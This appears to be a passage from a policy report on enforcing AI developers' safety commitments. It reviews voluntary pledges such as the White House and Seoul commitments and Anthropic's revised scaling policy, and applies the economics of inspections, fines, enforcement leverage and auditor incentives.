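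The chemical industry later tightened its programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later said, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

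### When firms do police themselves

Responsible Care had almost no enforcement behind it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied promises made under a regulator with real powers. They examined which American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act improved after committing to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003.

Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep theirs. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

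The result on threats has two possible explanations. Threats may weaken a firm's willingness to do the right thing, which is close to Short and Toffel's own explanation. Or the firms that promise under threat may differ from other firms to begin with, and promise because they want the threat to go away. In that case, removing the threat would produce fewer promises and no better conduct. Either way, a regulator should expect less from a pledge that a company signs during an investigation.

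In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) studied firms that reported their own violations, which regulators usually reward with a smaller penalty. Regulators also treated self-reporting as a sign of good management and shifted inspections away from these firms. Toffel and Short judged that this shift was justified because the firms' compliance and environmental performance both improved.

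Compliance alone would have been weak evidence, since a plant with fewer inspections will also have fewer recorded violations. Pollution is a better measure because it happens whether or not an inspector visits. In the 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found that accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution became less common at plants that had committed to police themselves. However, they found strong evidence of this only at plants with clean records and none at plants with a troubled history, so a self-report from a plant with a troubled history gave regulators little reason to reduce scrutiny.

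### How volunteers can flatter a programme

Firms that join a programme differ from those that stay out. Studies like these have to account for this *selection* because it can look exactly like an effect of the programme.

Suppose that out of 100 factories, 50 are careful and commit 2 violations a year each, and 50 are careless and commit 8. A voluntary programme attracts 40 of the careful ones and 10 of the careless ones, and changes nobody's behaviour. Members then average 3.2 violations and non-members 6.8, so the programme appears to have cut violations by more than half, when the difference comes entirely from which factories joined.

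Comparing each factory with its own past would expose the mistake in this example, because every factory commits as many violations after joining as before. But this comparison would fail if factories tend to join when they are already improving. A new manager might both start repairing the valves and sign the pledge. Researchers can look for factories that didn't join but have a similar record and trend, but they can't match firms on a manager's intentions.

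In Responsible Care, by contrast, dirtier firms were more likely to join because they had more to gain from the code's protection. Simply comparing the pollution levels of members and non-members would have made the code look harmful even if it had no effect, so King and Lenox measured improvement instead.

Selection doesn't matter if the regulator is only deciding whom to inspect less often. For that it needs a reliable prediction, and a self-report from a firm with a clean record seems to provide one, whether the programme made the firm careful or the firm was careful already. But selection matters a great deal if the regulator is deciding whether to extend the programme to every firm, because the firms it would add are those that chose not to volunteer.

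### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting them from theft and sharing information. Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each question separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

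The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files a thief would need in order to run a model. Eleven companies scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues give the average for this area as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but with eleven zeros, only the lower figure is possible if none of the other companies scored above two-thirds.

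The most worrying result for a regulator is that only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. They got it because each had an agreement that let a federal institute test its models.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets a zero, though secrecy may be part of guarding them well. A company that publishes a good policy and ignores it can get full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undercut it.

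The highest average score, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is also misleading, because half the companies made no models that produce either and so passed automatically.

It is hard to tell whether the commitments changed anything, because the companies that scored higher may have differed from the others to begin with. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The forum may have helped its members, but they are also large developers that already had safety teams and reputations to protect. The seven companies that signed first scored higher than the eight that followed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies would do that to sell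 their products even without a commitment to the White House.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. Four more joined later. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month, the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reported a watchdog group's conclusion that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise. By December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had therefore not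 published one.

It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but harder to tell what the framework commits it to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so a demanding standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

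Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has thought of yet. None scored above 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" instead of firmly committing to major steps like pausing development.

This judgment covers only the wording of the promises, not whether the company kept them. But the wording limits what anyone can learn about performance later, since a company that has promised to "consider" a pause can never be shown to have broken that promise. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a further reason to be vague. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

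Nobody has yet thoroughly assessed whether the companies follow their own frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this to how new most frameworks are, how little information is public and the lack of any standard external audit.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any government asked for one. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. It also required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

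Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that pledge. In place of a pause, it offers a published "roadmap" of safety goals and regular reports that estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models, with provision for outside review. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification gives a regulator nothing to rely on.

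The main reason for the change was competition. If a company stops while its rivals carry on, it loses its lead and the world may be no safer. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

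Critics thought the pledge was valuable only because of that impression. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any developer's safety promises.

Karnofsky has the better case on what the text allowed. Anthropic openly changed a policy that it had reserved the right to change. Even the Seoul commitments allow this. They include a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks can't be kept below the company's own thresholds, but *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces a clause that lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. The critics are right, though, about what the pledge was worth. A regulator would most want a developer to be bound to pause when the race is close, which is also when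 the pledge allowed Anthropic to drop it.

Anthropic seems to have suffered little for retreating from its commitment to pause. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a new edition of its safety rankings. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments. Anthropic still came first, with a C+. A company can't lose its place in a ranking through a retreat that its closest rivals have also made. By November Anthropic was days from its stock-market debut, so the change evidently hadn't driven investors away, and it may have reassured some of them.

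Anthropic may still have lost some trust among researchers and officials, which is harder to observe. But a regulator should lower its estimate of how much a developer would lose by abandoning the next such pledge. If breaking a public promise costs $1 million instead of the $10 million in the earlier example, an evasive developer's expected loss falls from $7 million to $700,000, so the developer will make the promise for almost any reward.

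### Reading a developer's record

A regulator can start by listing promises that have a date and a result somebody can check. The list would include the deadlines attached to the White House Accord and several promises from Anthropic's history of its policy, but not a promise to "prioritise safety".

| What Anthropic promised | What happened | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| To test its models at least every three months | By October 2024 it had finished one round three days late; it then extended the interval to six months | A small breach that it reported itself, then an announced weakening |
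| To protect its most capable models against theft by most insiders | In May 2025 it excluded more kinds of insider from the standard | An announced weakening |
| To write a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 | It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Kept so far |
| To finish an internal review of its data retention policies | It announced in April 2026 that it had done so | Kept, on the company's word |

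Judging Anthropic by its number of breaches would be unfair. It missed a deadline by three days, but the public knows this only because the company had set a deadline, reviewed its own compliance and published the result. A developer with a vaguer policy and no such review would have no breaches on record.

Announced revisions need a separate column because they may be reasonable. Anthropic claimed that its old testing interval led to rushed work, and it may be right. The timing of a revision helps show whether the developer learned something or wanted to avoid an obligation. Anthropic described its May 2025 change to a security standard as minor, but made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

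Developers don't announce many of their revisions. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 30 per cent of the changes that mattered, the company's own account of the revision didn't mention the subject. The figure is 64 per cent if it includes changes where the account mentioned the subject but didn't say how it had changed. On this broader measure, 70 per cent of weakened commitments went unannounced, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones.

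These figures are provisional. Zhu is the preprint's only author, and the first round of coding was done by a Claude model, whose maker is one of the companies under study. Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries by hand, but no second person coded them independently. The basic pattern is still believable because Zhu has collected and catalogued the documents, so anyone can compare them.

Publishing a marked-up copy of each new version, with every change shown, would solve most of the problem. Anthropic does this for its smaller revisions, but its list of versions shows no marked-up copy for 3.0, although that version changed almost everything. California requires a developer to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, and Zhu argues that the developer should also have to list each commitment it has changed. Until developers do this, a regulator should save its own dated copies,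 because Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a document with a different text under the same version label or at the same address.

The hardest part of checking a developer's past promises is finding out how it behaves when no one is monitoring it. The plants Short and Toffel studied kept their promises more reliably under close surveillance, so a developer's good record under heavy scrutiny may not last once the scrutiny ends.

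Suppose a developer has kept 19 out of 20 promises that the public could check. An auditor then picks ten internal promises, such as logging everything the company's AI agents do, and reads the records from the months before the audit was announced. If the developer kept only six of the ten, 60 per cent is a better forecast of its private conduct than 95 per cent. With only ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent, but the auditor can narrow that range by checking more promises.

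The METR team that moved into Anthropic in October 2026 could make a similar comparison if it can see logs from the summer before it arrived. A sharp improvement after October would be a good reason to keep the team there, but it wouldn't prove that Anthropic had been dishonest, because companies often behave better when outsiders are watching and the August incidents had already prompted changes.

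## Setting inspections and penalties

A developer's compliance record depends partly on how often anyone inspected the developer and how severe the penalty for a breach would have been. The regulator can partly control both, within its budget and the law.

### When a fine is enough

In a single round, a fine deters evasion if

chance of detection × fine > gain from evasion.

*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) traces this rule to Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which a lawbreaker treats a fine like any other cost.

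The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €40 billion and would gain €300 million by skipping a safety test that the law requires. Its maximum fine is €1.2 billion, so it complies only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 25 per cent (300/1,200).

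That figure is a minimum because it assumes the maximum fine. If the developer expects to pay half the maximum, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the developer pays at once. With an annual *w* of 0.8, the maximum fine of €1.2 billion is worth about €610 million today if it is three years away, and the chance of detection has to exceed 49 per cent. If the fine is ten years away, it is worth about €130 million today, and even certain detection wouldn't deter the developer.

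*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the EU's AI Office five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years. This would stop a developer from escaping a fine by stalling, but the fine would lose most of its deterrent effect if the office used all the extra time.

A regulator detects a breach only if it inspects the developer and the inspection finds the problem. In the illustration, inspecting half of all developers with a test that finds 40 per cent of hidden breaches gives a 20 per cent chance of detection, which is too low. Inspecting only a third of them with a test that finds 90 per cent of hidden breaches raises the chance to 30 per cent, which is enough.

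Heyes gives another reason to prefer thorough inspections to frequent ones, which is that firms can make themselves harder to inspect. A factory can add clean but useless equipment, for example, so that an inspector who checks only a few places is less likely to find the illegal outlet. In his model, firms spend more on such tricks when inspections are more frequent and less when they are more thorough. Once firms have adjusted, more frequent inspections or higher fines can even increase environmental damage. An AI developer could make itself harder to inspect with little effort, by keeping sparse logs or discussing awkward results only in person.

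### What the law allows

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the two sets of duties that EU law places on developers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. If a model could cause widespread harm, its developer must also test it for weaknesses and misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. Both sets of duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market.

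The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can also evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A restriction may deter a large developer more than a fine. If the developer in the illustration earned a fifth of its turnover in Europe, three months off that market would cost it €2 billion in sales, though it would also save some expenses.

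The AI Office first used its new powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security and independent testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training material nor joined informal talks about compliance.

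In October, the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's security incidents. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations might begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers.

The EU punishes banned uses of AI more heavily. Since 2 December 2026, a company that offers a system for making sexual images of people without their consent can be fined up to 7 per cent of its turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €2.8 billion. With an 11 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine at that maximum would exceed a gain of €300 million.

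American state laws set much lower maximum penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

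If evasion is worth $300 million, a $1 million fine won't deter it even if the developer is certain to be caught. The developer also has to consider bad publicity and lawsuits, such as California's against OpenAI. But a state that wants its fines to influence developers has to find a way to make small fines a stronger deterrent.

### Making a small fine go further

American environmental agencies have long had this problem. Heyes cites figures from Connecticut, where officials recorded 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221. The one-round rule predicts that hardly any firm would comply under such weak enforcement, yet American firms complied most of the time.

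Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) describes how a regulator can strengthen deterrence by inspecting firms with a bad record more often. A firm caught in a breach then faces closer inspection later as well as a fine now. This extra deterrence is called *enforcement leverage*.

Suppose complying costs a firm 10 per period and the fine is 20. Each period, the regulator inspects 10 per cent of firms in a lenient group and 40 per cent of those in a strict group. If it catches a firm in the lenient group evading, it fines the firm and moves it to the strict group. A firm in the strict group returns to the lenient one when an inspector finds it complying. Each firm's *w* is 0.9.

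Consider a firm that evades while it is in the lenient group and complies while it is in the strict one. Let *L* be its expected cost, now and in the future, when it starts in the lenient group, and *S* its expected cost when it starts in the strict group. Then

*L* = 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (0.1*S* + 0.9*L*)

*S* = 10 + 0.9 × (0.4*L* + 0.6*S*)

Solving the two equations gives *L* = 33.1 and *S* = 47.6. The same method gives the cost of every other plan.

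| Plan | Cost starting in the lenient group | Cost starting in the strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Evade when lenient, comply when strict | 33.1 | 47.6 |
| Always evade | 48.4 | 80 |
| Always comply | 100 | 100 |
| Comply when lenient, evade when strict | 100 | 80 |

The plan in the top row costs the firm the least, whichever group it starts in. In the strict group, complying costs 10 and evading costs 0.4 × 20, or 8, in expected fines. But complying also gives the firm a 40 per cent chance of moving to the lenient group next period, which would save it 14.5. That chance is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 14.5, or 5.2, today, which is more than the extra 2 that complying costs, so the firm complies. In the lenient group, complying still costs 10, but evading costs 2 in expected fines and 1.3 for the risk of moving to the strict group, so the firm evades.

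In each period, a tenth of the firms in the lenient group move to the strict one, and four-tenths of those in the strict group move back. The two flows balance when four-fifths of firms are in the lenient group. The average firm therefore complies 20 per cent of the time, and the regulator inspects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40, or 16 per cent, of firms per period. If it inspected all firms at that same rate, the expected fine would be 3.2, too low to make any firm comply. With a single rate for all firms, it would have to inspect more than half of them each period to get any compliance.

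The regulator can raise compliance by making it harder to leave the strict group. If only half of the firms that pass an inspection there are allowed to leave, compliance rises from 20 to 33 per cent, while the inspection rate rises only from 16 to 20 per cent. But if fewer than about 18 per cent are allowed to leave, firms in the strict group stop complying because they have too little to gain by improving, as do firms on a permanent blacklist.

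Leverage suits some duties better than others. Compliance a third of the time may be a good result for routine paperwork if developers would otherwise never comply, but it isn't acceptable for a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. For such a test, a regulator needs either a penalty large enough to deter violations in any single round or a check that the developer must pass before release.

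### Testing enforcement leverage

Harrington assumed that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that his result doesn't necessarily hold when firms differ and the regulator can't observe their costs.

In the illustration, under the original rules for leaving the strict group, firms in that group comply as long as compliance costs them less than about 19.4. If it costs half of all firms 10 and the other half 25, every high-cost firm eventually gets caught, moves to the strict group and stays there, evading and paying fines. Most of the regulator's effort then goes to firms it can't influence. The average inspection rate rises from 16 to 28 per cent, while compliance falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

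This matters for AI because often only the developer knows what a safety measure costs. If a developer stays in the strict group for a long time without improving, the regulator probably needs a heavier penalty or a cheaper way for the developer to comply.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested Harrington's scheme on 114 Purdue University students, who earned real money and repeatedly chose whether to comply. Students in the lenient group faced a 20 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 50. Those in the strict group faced a 50 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 300.

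The most informative version set the cost of compliance at 200, above the strict group's expected fine of 150. When 90 per cent of students who passed an inspection could leave the strict group, the prospect of leaving should have made everyone in the group comply. They complied 63 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent with more experience. When only 10 per cent could leave, compliance should have fallen to zero, but it fell only to 51 per cent.

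Leverage worked, but far less sharply than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan could explain most of the difference by assuming that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost them more. Risk aversion didn't help explain it. A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on an incentive that only slightly favours compliance. AI developers have the resources to calculate more carefully than students, but they too make many decisions by habit or under pressure.

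Some evidence also comes from real firms. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study by Helland in which American pulp and paper mills faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters after officials found a violation. This shows that regulators use something like Harrington's scheme, but it doesn't show that the scheme works. Eckert's study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

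In theory, a regulator can greatly reduce violations by adding a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. But if inspectors sometimes accuse a compliant firm by mistake, every firm eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them every period. This would be a serious risk in AI, where experts can disagree about whether a test was adequate.

A regulator that finds a violation could also audit the developer's earlier conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe a tax experiment in which an auditor who found cheating then audited either future years or previous ones. Auditing future years worked less well because people could cheat until they were caught, then report honestly until the extra audits ended. That strategy didn't protect them when the auditor checked previous years. Pollution inspectors can rarely do this because they can't measure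 past emissions. But an AI developer's computers can record every test and every action its agents take, so a regulator could check earlier conduct if the developer had to keep the records and couldn't alter them.

### Trading tolerance for compliance

A regulator can also gain leverage by linking several duties. Heyes describes a model he developed with Neil Rickman (1999), in which an agency ignores a violation in one area in return for compliance in another.

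Suppose a firm has two duties that each cost 15 to meet, and the maximum fine for breaching either is 10. Even if the agency catches every violation, the firm will breach both duties and pay 20 in fines rather than spend 30 on compliance. The agency then offers to overlook one breach if the firm meets the other duty, and threatens to fine both breaches if it doesn't. Meeting one duty costs the firm 15, which is less than 20, so it accepts. The firm now meets one duty instead of neither, and the agency collects no fines.

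The same offer does harm when each duty costs less than the fine. A firm that could meet each duty for 8 would have met both to avoid the fines, but with the offer it meets only one. An agency that doesn't know firms' costs can't limit the offer to those that need it. Whether the offer helps overall depends on how many firms have costs per duty between one and two times the fine, and how many would have met both duties anyway.

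The value of a deal to an AI regulator depends mainly on which duties it trades. Accepting a late copyright summary in return for a full security test could be a good trade if the regulator cares more about security. The reverse trade would raise measured compliance by the same amount. The agency may also lack the legal authority to waive a duty, and the authors or artists whom the copyright summary protects would have good reason to object.

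Outside lawsuits can undermine both this kind of deal and Harrington's scheme. An agency may let a known violator off because doing so gets it more compliance elsewhere. Heyes points out that if a campaign group then sues the violator, the firm loses the leniency the agency promised, and overall compliance may fall. AI developers in the United States answer to several states and federal agencies and can also be sued by private parties, so a regulator there can rarely guarantee that a breach it overlooks will go unpunished.

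### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes a more general way to combine leniency and punishment, called the *enforcement pyramid*. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and advice. If these fail, it sends a warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then seeks a criminal one. At the top, it suspends or revokes the firm's licence. The regulator moves up when a firm resists and back down when the firm cooperates, much like tit for tat with several degrees of punishment. Most cases should end near the base, because firms know the penalties will get heavier if they keep resisting.

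Starting with persuasion makes sense when the regulator can't tell a mistake from evasion. Suppose ten developers file incomplete incident reports, seven because they misread the rule and three because they are hiding something. If the regulator fines all ten, it antagonises seven that would have corrected the mistake anyway. If it sends each a letter explaining the rule, the seven comply, and the regulator can concentrate on the other three. But those three get more time to hide the problem.

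The EU's approach has some of these features. In August, the AI Office sent requests for training summaries to the companies that hadn't joined its informal talks. If a request doesn't produce enough information, the office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. Above evaluation come fines and restrictions on market access. A state that can only impose a $1 million fine has a much shorter pyramid, and a large developer may see little difference between its base and its top.

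The evidence on the pyramid is mixed. *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) surveyed Australian businesses that the competition regulator had investigated. It found little evidence that officials moved up and down the pyramid in response to firms' conduct, and only slight evidence that firms behaved better when officials did so. Businesses that felt officials had treated them fairly had better attitudes, but this didn't lead to better behaviour.

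The American workplace studies give more support to the upper levels of the pyramid, since routine inspections reduced injuries only when they led to a penalty. But Short and Toffel found that firms kept their promises less reliably after an explicit threat, which suggests that a regulator shouldn't mention its most severe sanctions in every conversation. These studies support having severe sanctions available more clearly than they support escalating one step at a time.

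Escalating gradually is also dangerous if the harm could be severe and irreversible. A regulator can send two letters about missing documents before it escalates, but if a developer is about to release a model whose safeguards have failed, the regulator should start with a much stronger measure.

### How far to relax checks after good conduct

A developer that has behaved well will expect fewer inspections, and Harrington's scheme depends on granting them. But a regulator can easily mistake a lack of evidence of violations for good conduct. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the US government's auditors that only 3 per cent of the pollution sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. Officials had listed a source as compliant unless they could show that it wasn't.

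*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) studies how inspections and effort change over time. An overseer decides whether to keep approving someone whose work may be high or low quality, and can learn the quality only by paying for an inspection. Effort makes high quality more likely, but nobody can observe it directly. The overseer can't impose fines or commit to future inspections.

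After a successful inspection, the overseer has no reason to check again soon. The other party knows this and stops making an effort. The overseer gradually becomes less confident and begins to inspect at random, which restores some effort. A failed inspection can end the relationship or lead to a recovery, in which the other party works as hard as it can until a scheduled inspection. Achim and Knoepfle mention that America's workplace-safety agency has set a minimum of two years between inspections, and that relations between aid donors and recipients often go through such cycles.

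The regulator can also use the model to estimate how long to rely on a clean inspection. Suppose that, if a developer makes no effort, its safeguards will fail after two years on average. The regulator's confidence in them then falls from 100 per cent on the day of the inspection to 78 per cent after six months and 61 per cent after a year. If the harm from trusting failed safeguards is three times the benefit of trusting working ones, the regulator needs to be at least 75 per cent confident, so it has to check again within seven months. If the safeguards would fail after only six months on average, perhaps because the developer keeps changing its models, the regulator has to check again in less than eight weeks.

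Achim and Knoepfle show that cheaper inspections don't always help, because the overseer may inspect so often that the relationship is no longer worth much to the other party, which then stops trying. They also find that letting the other party report its own quality can help a relationship recover when trust is low, but doesn't help when trust is high, because the two sides' interests are then too opposed.

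Many of these problems arise because the overseer can't commit to inspecting someone it currently trusts. If it could, the best policy for a relationship worth keeping would be to inspect at a constant rate, and the other party would always make an effort. This is a good argument for a legal minimum rate of random inspections that officials couldn't waive for a developer they trust.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, reach a compatible conclusion from a model in which users, not regulators, do the checking. Trust in this model means checking less often. One type of user checks a developer every time until it has behaved safely three times in a row, and then checks only a quarter of the time. If one of these later checks reveals unsafe conduct, the user goes back to checking every time. If the developer is always safe, this user makes an average of 4.75 checks over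 ten rounds instead of ten.

In simulations, developers and users gradually copied whichever strategies were doing well. The good outcome, in which developers are safe and people use their products, requires penalties greater than the cost of safety and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally. In one set of simulations, the penalty was only a fifth of what safety cost the developer, and a safe product was worth 4 to its user. When checks were cheap, developers still became safe. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, because users stopped checking once developers were safe, and developers then became unsafe again. When a check cost 1, most developers became unsafe and users abandoned the technology.

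A regulator can't apply these figures directly, because users punish a developer by leaving, while a regulator may have no comparable sanction. But both models suggest that a regulator should check less often after good conduct, without stopping the checks or making them predictable. AI developers also change their products much faster than factories do, so the regulator should return to closer checks for a major new AI model, even if the developer's record is clean.

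### Paying auditors to look hard

A regulator that relies on outside auditors has to make sure they look hard for problems. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows how paying auditors for each violation they find can fail to achieve this.

In the model, auditors choose whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to be safe. Good methods cost an auditor 1 and detect 60 per cent of unsafe conduct, while poor ones cost nothing extra and detect none. Suppose the government pays an auditor 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. Companies with good auditors behave safely, so those auditors earn no payments and lose the 1 they invested, while auditors with poor methods lose nothing. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again.

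Bova et al. recommend that the government pay every auditor and withdraw the payment if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. A good auditor whose client behaves safely keeps the payment of 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2. An auditor with poor methods attracts unsafe conduct, fails to detect it and loses the payment if the government finds out. The government is paying for deterrence, which is valuable even when the auditor finds nothing.

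For this to work, the government has to learn about the conduct that auditors missed, perhaps by investigating incidents or repeating a few audits itself. It also has to avoid setting the payment too high, which would encourage strict auditing where the risks are low and slow down useful products. The main results assume 50 AI companies, and Bova et al. found weaker benefits with about ten, which is closer to the number at the frontier. Under the White House Accord, companies hire their own auditors, so a government would need another way to hold those auditors accountable, such as a licence it could withdraw from one that missed an obvious problem.

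### When weak rules make products less safe

Even a well-enforced rule can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. Many AI products come from two companies, a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medicine. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a case in which both companies can invest in safety, they share the revenue, and the developer moves first.

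In one example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. Each company then receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of about 0.19.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. The specialist spends 0.49², or 0.240, to earn 0.245, so it still makes a small profit. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, and the product is less safe than it was before the law. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak standard for the specialist has this effect however the two divide the revenue, as long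 as each gets a share.

Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to bring the product to 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.25. Both earn more than they did without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. They couldn't have achieved this by agreement alone, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would have earned more by adding less than it had promised.

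The result depends on customers paying more for safer products, which they may not do when the harm falls on other people. It also assumes that companies always obey the standard, so it applies only where inspections and penalties are strong enough to make them comply. But it is a good reason to be wary of proposals to regulate only the uses of AI and not the underlying models. The EU avoids the simplest form of this mistake by placing duties on the model's developer, including a duty to tell the companies that build on the model about its limits.

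## Making the regulator's threats and promises believable

A developer deciding whether to evade a rule cares less about the regulator's powers than about whether the regulator will use them. Developers can foresee that the regulator may skip inspections to save money, and that it may be tempted to break a promise of leniency once a developer has confessed.

### Why a regulator may never inspect

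In the rule for expected fines, the chance of detection is fixed, but the regulator sets it anew each time it decides whether to send an inspector. Franckx (2001), in *Reputation effects in regulatory enforcement*, considered an agency that can't commit in advance, in a setting where punishing offenders has no social benefit in itself. In a single round, such an agency won't inspect at all.

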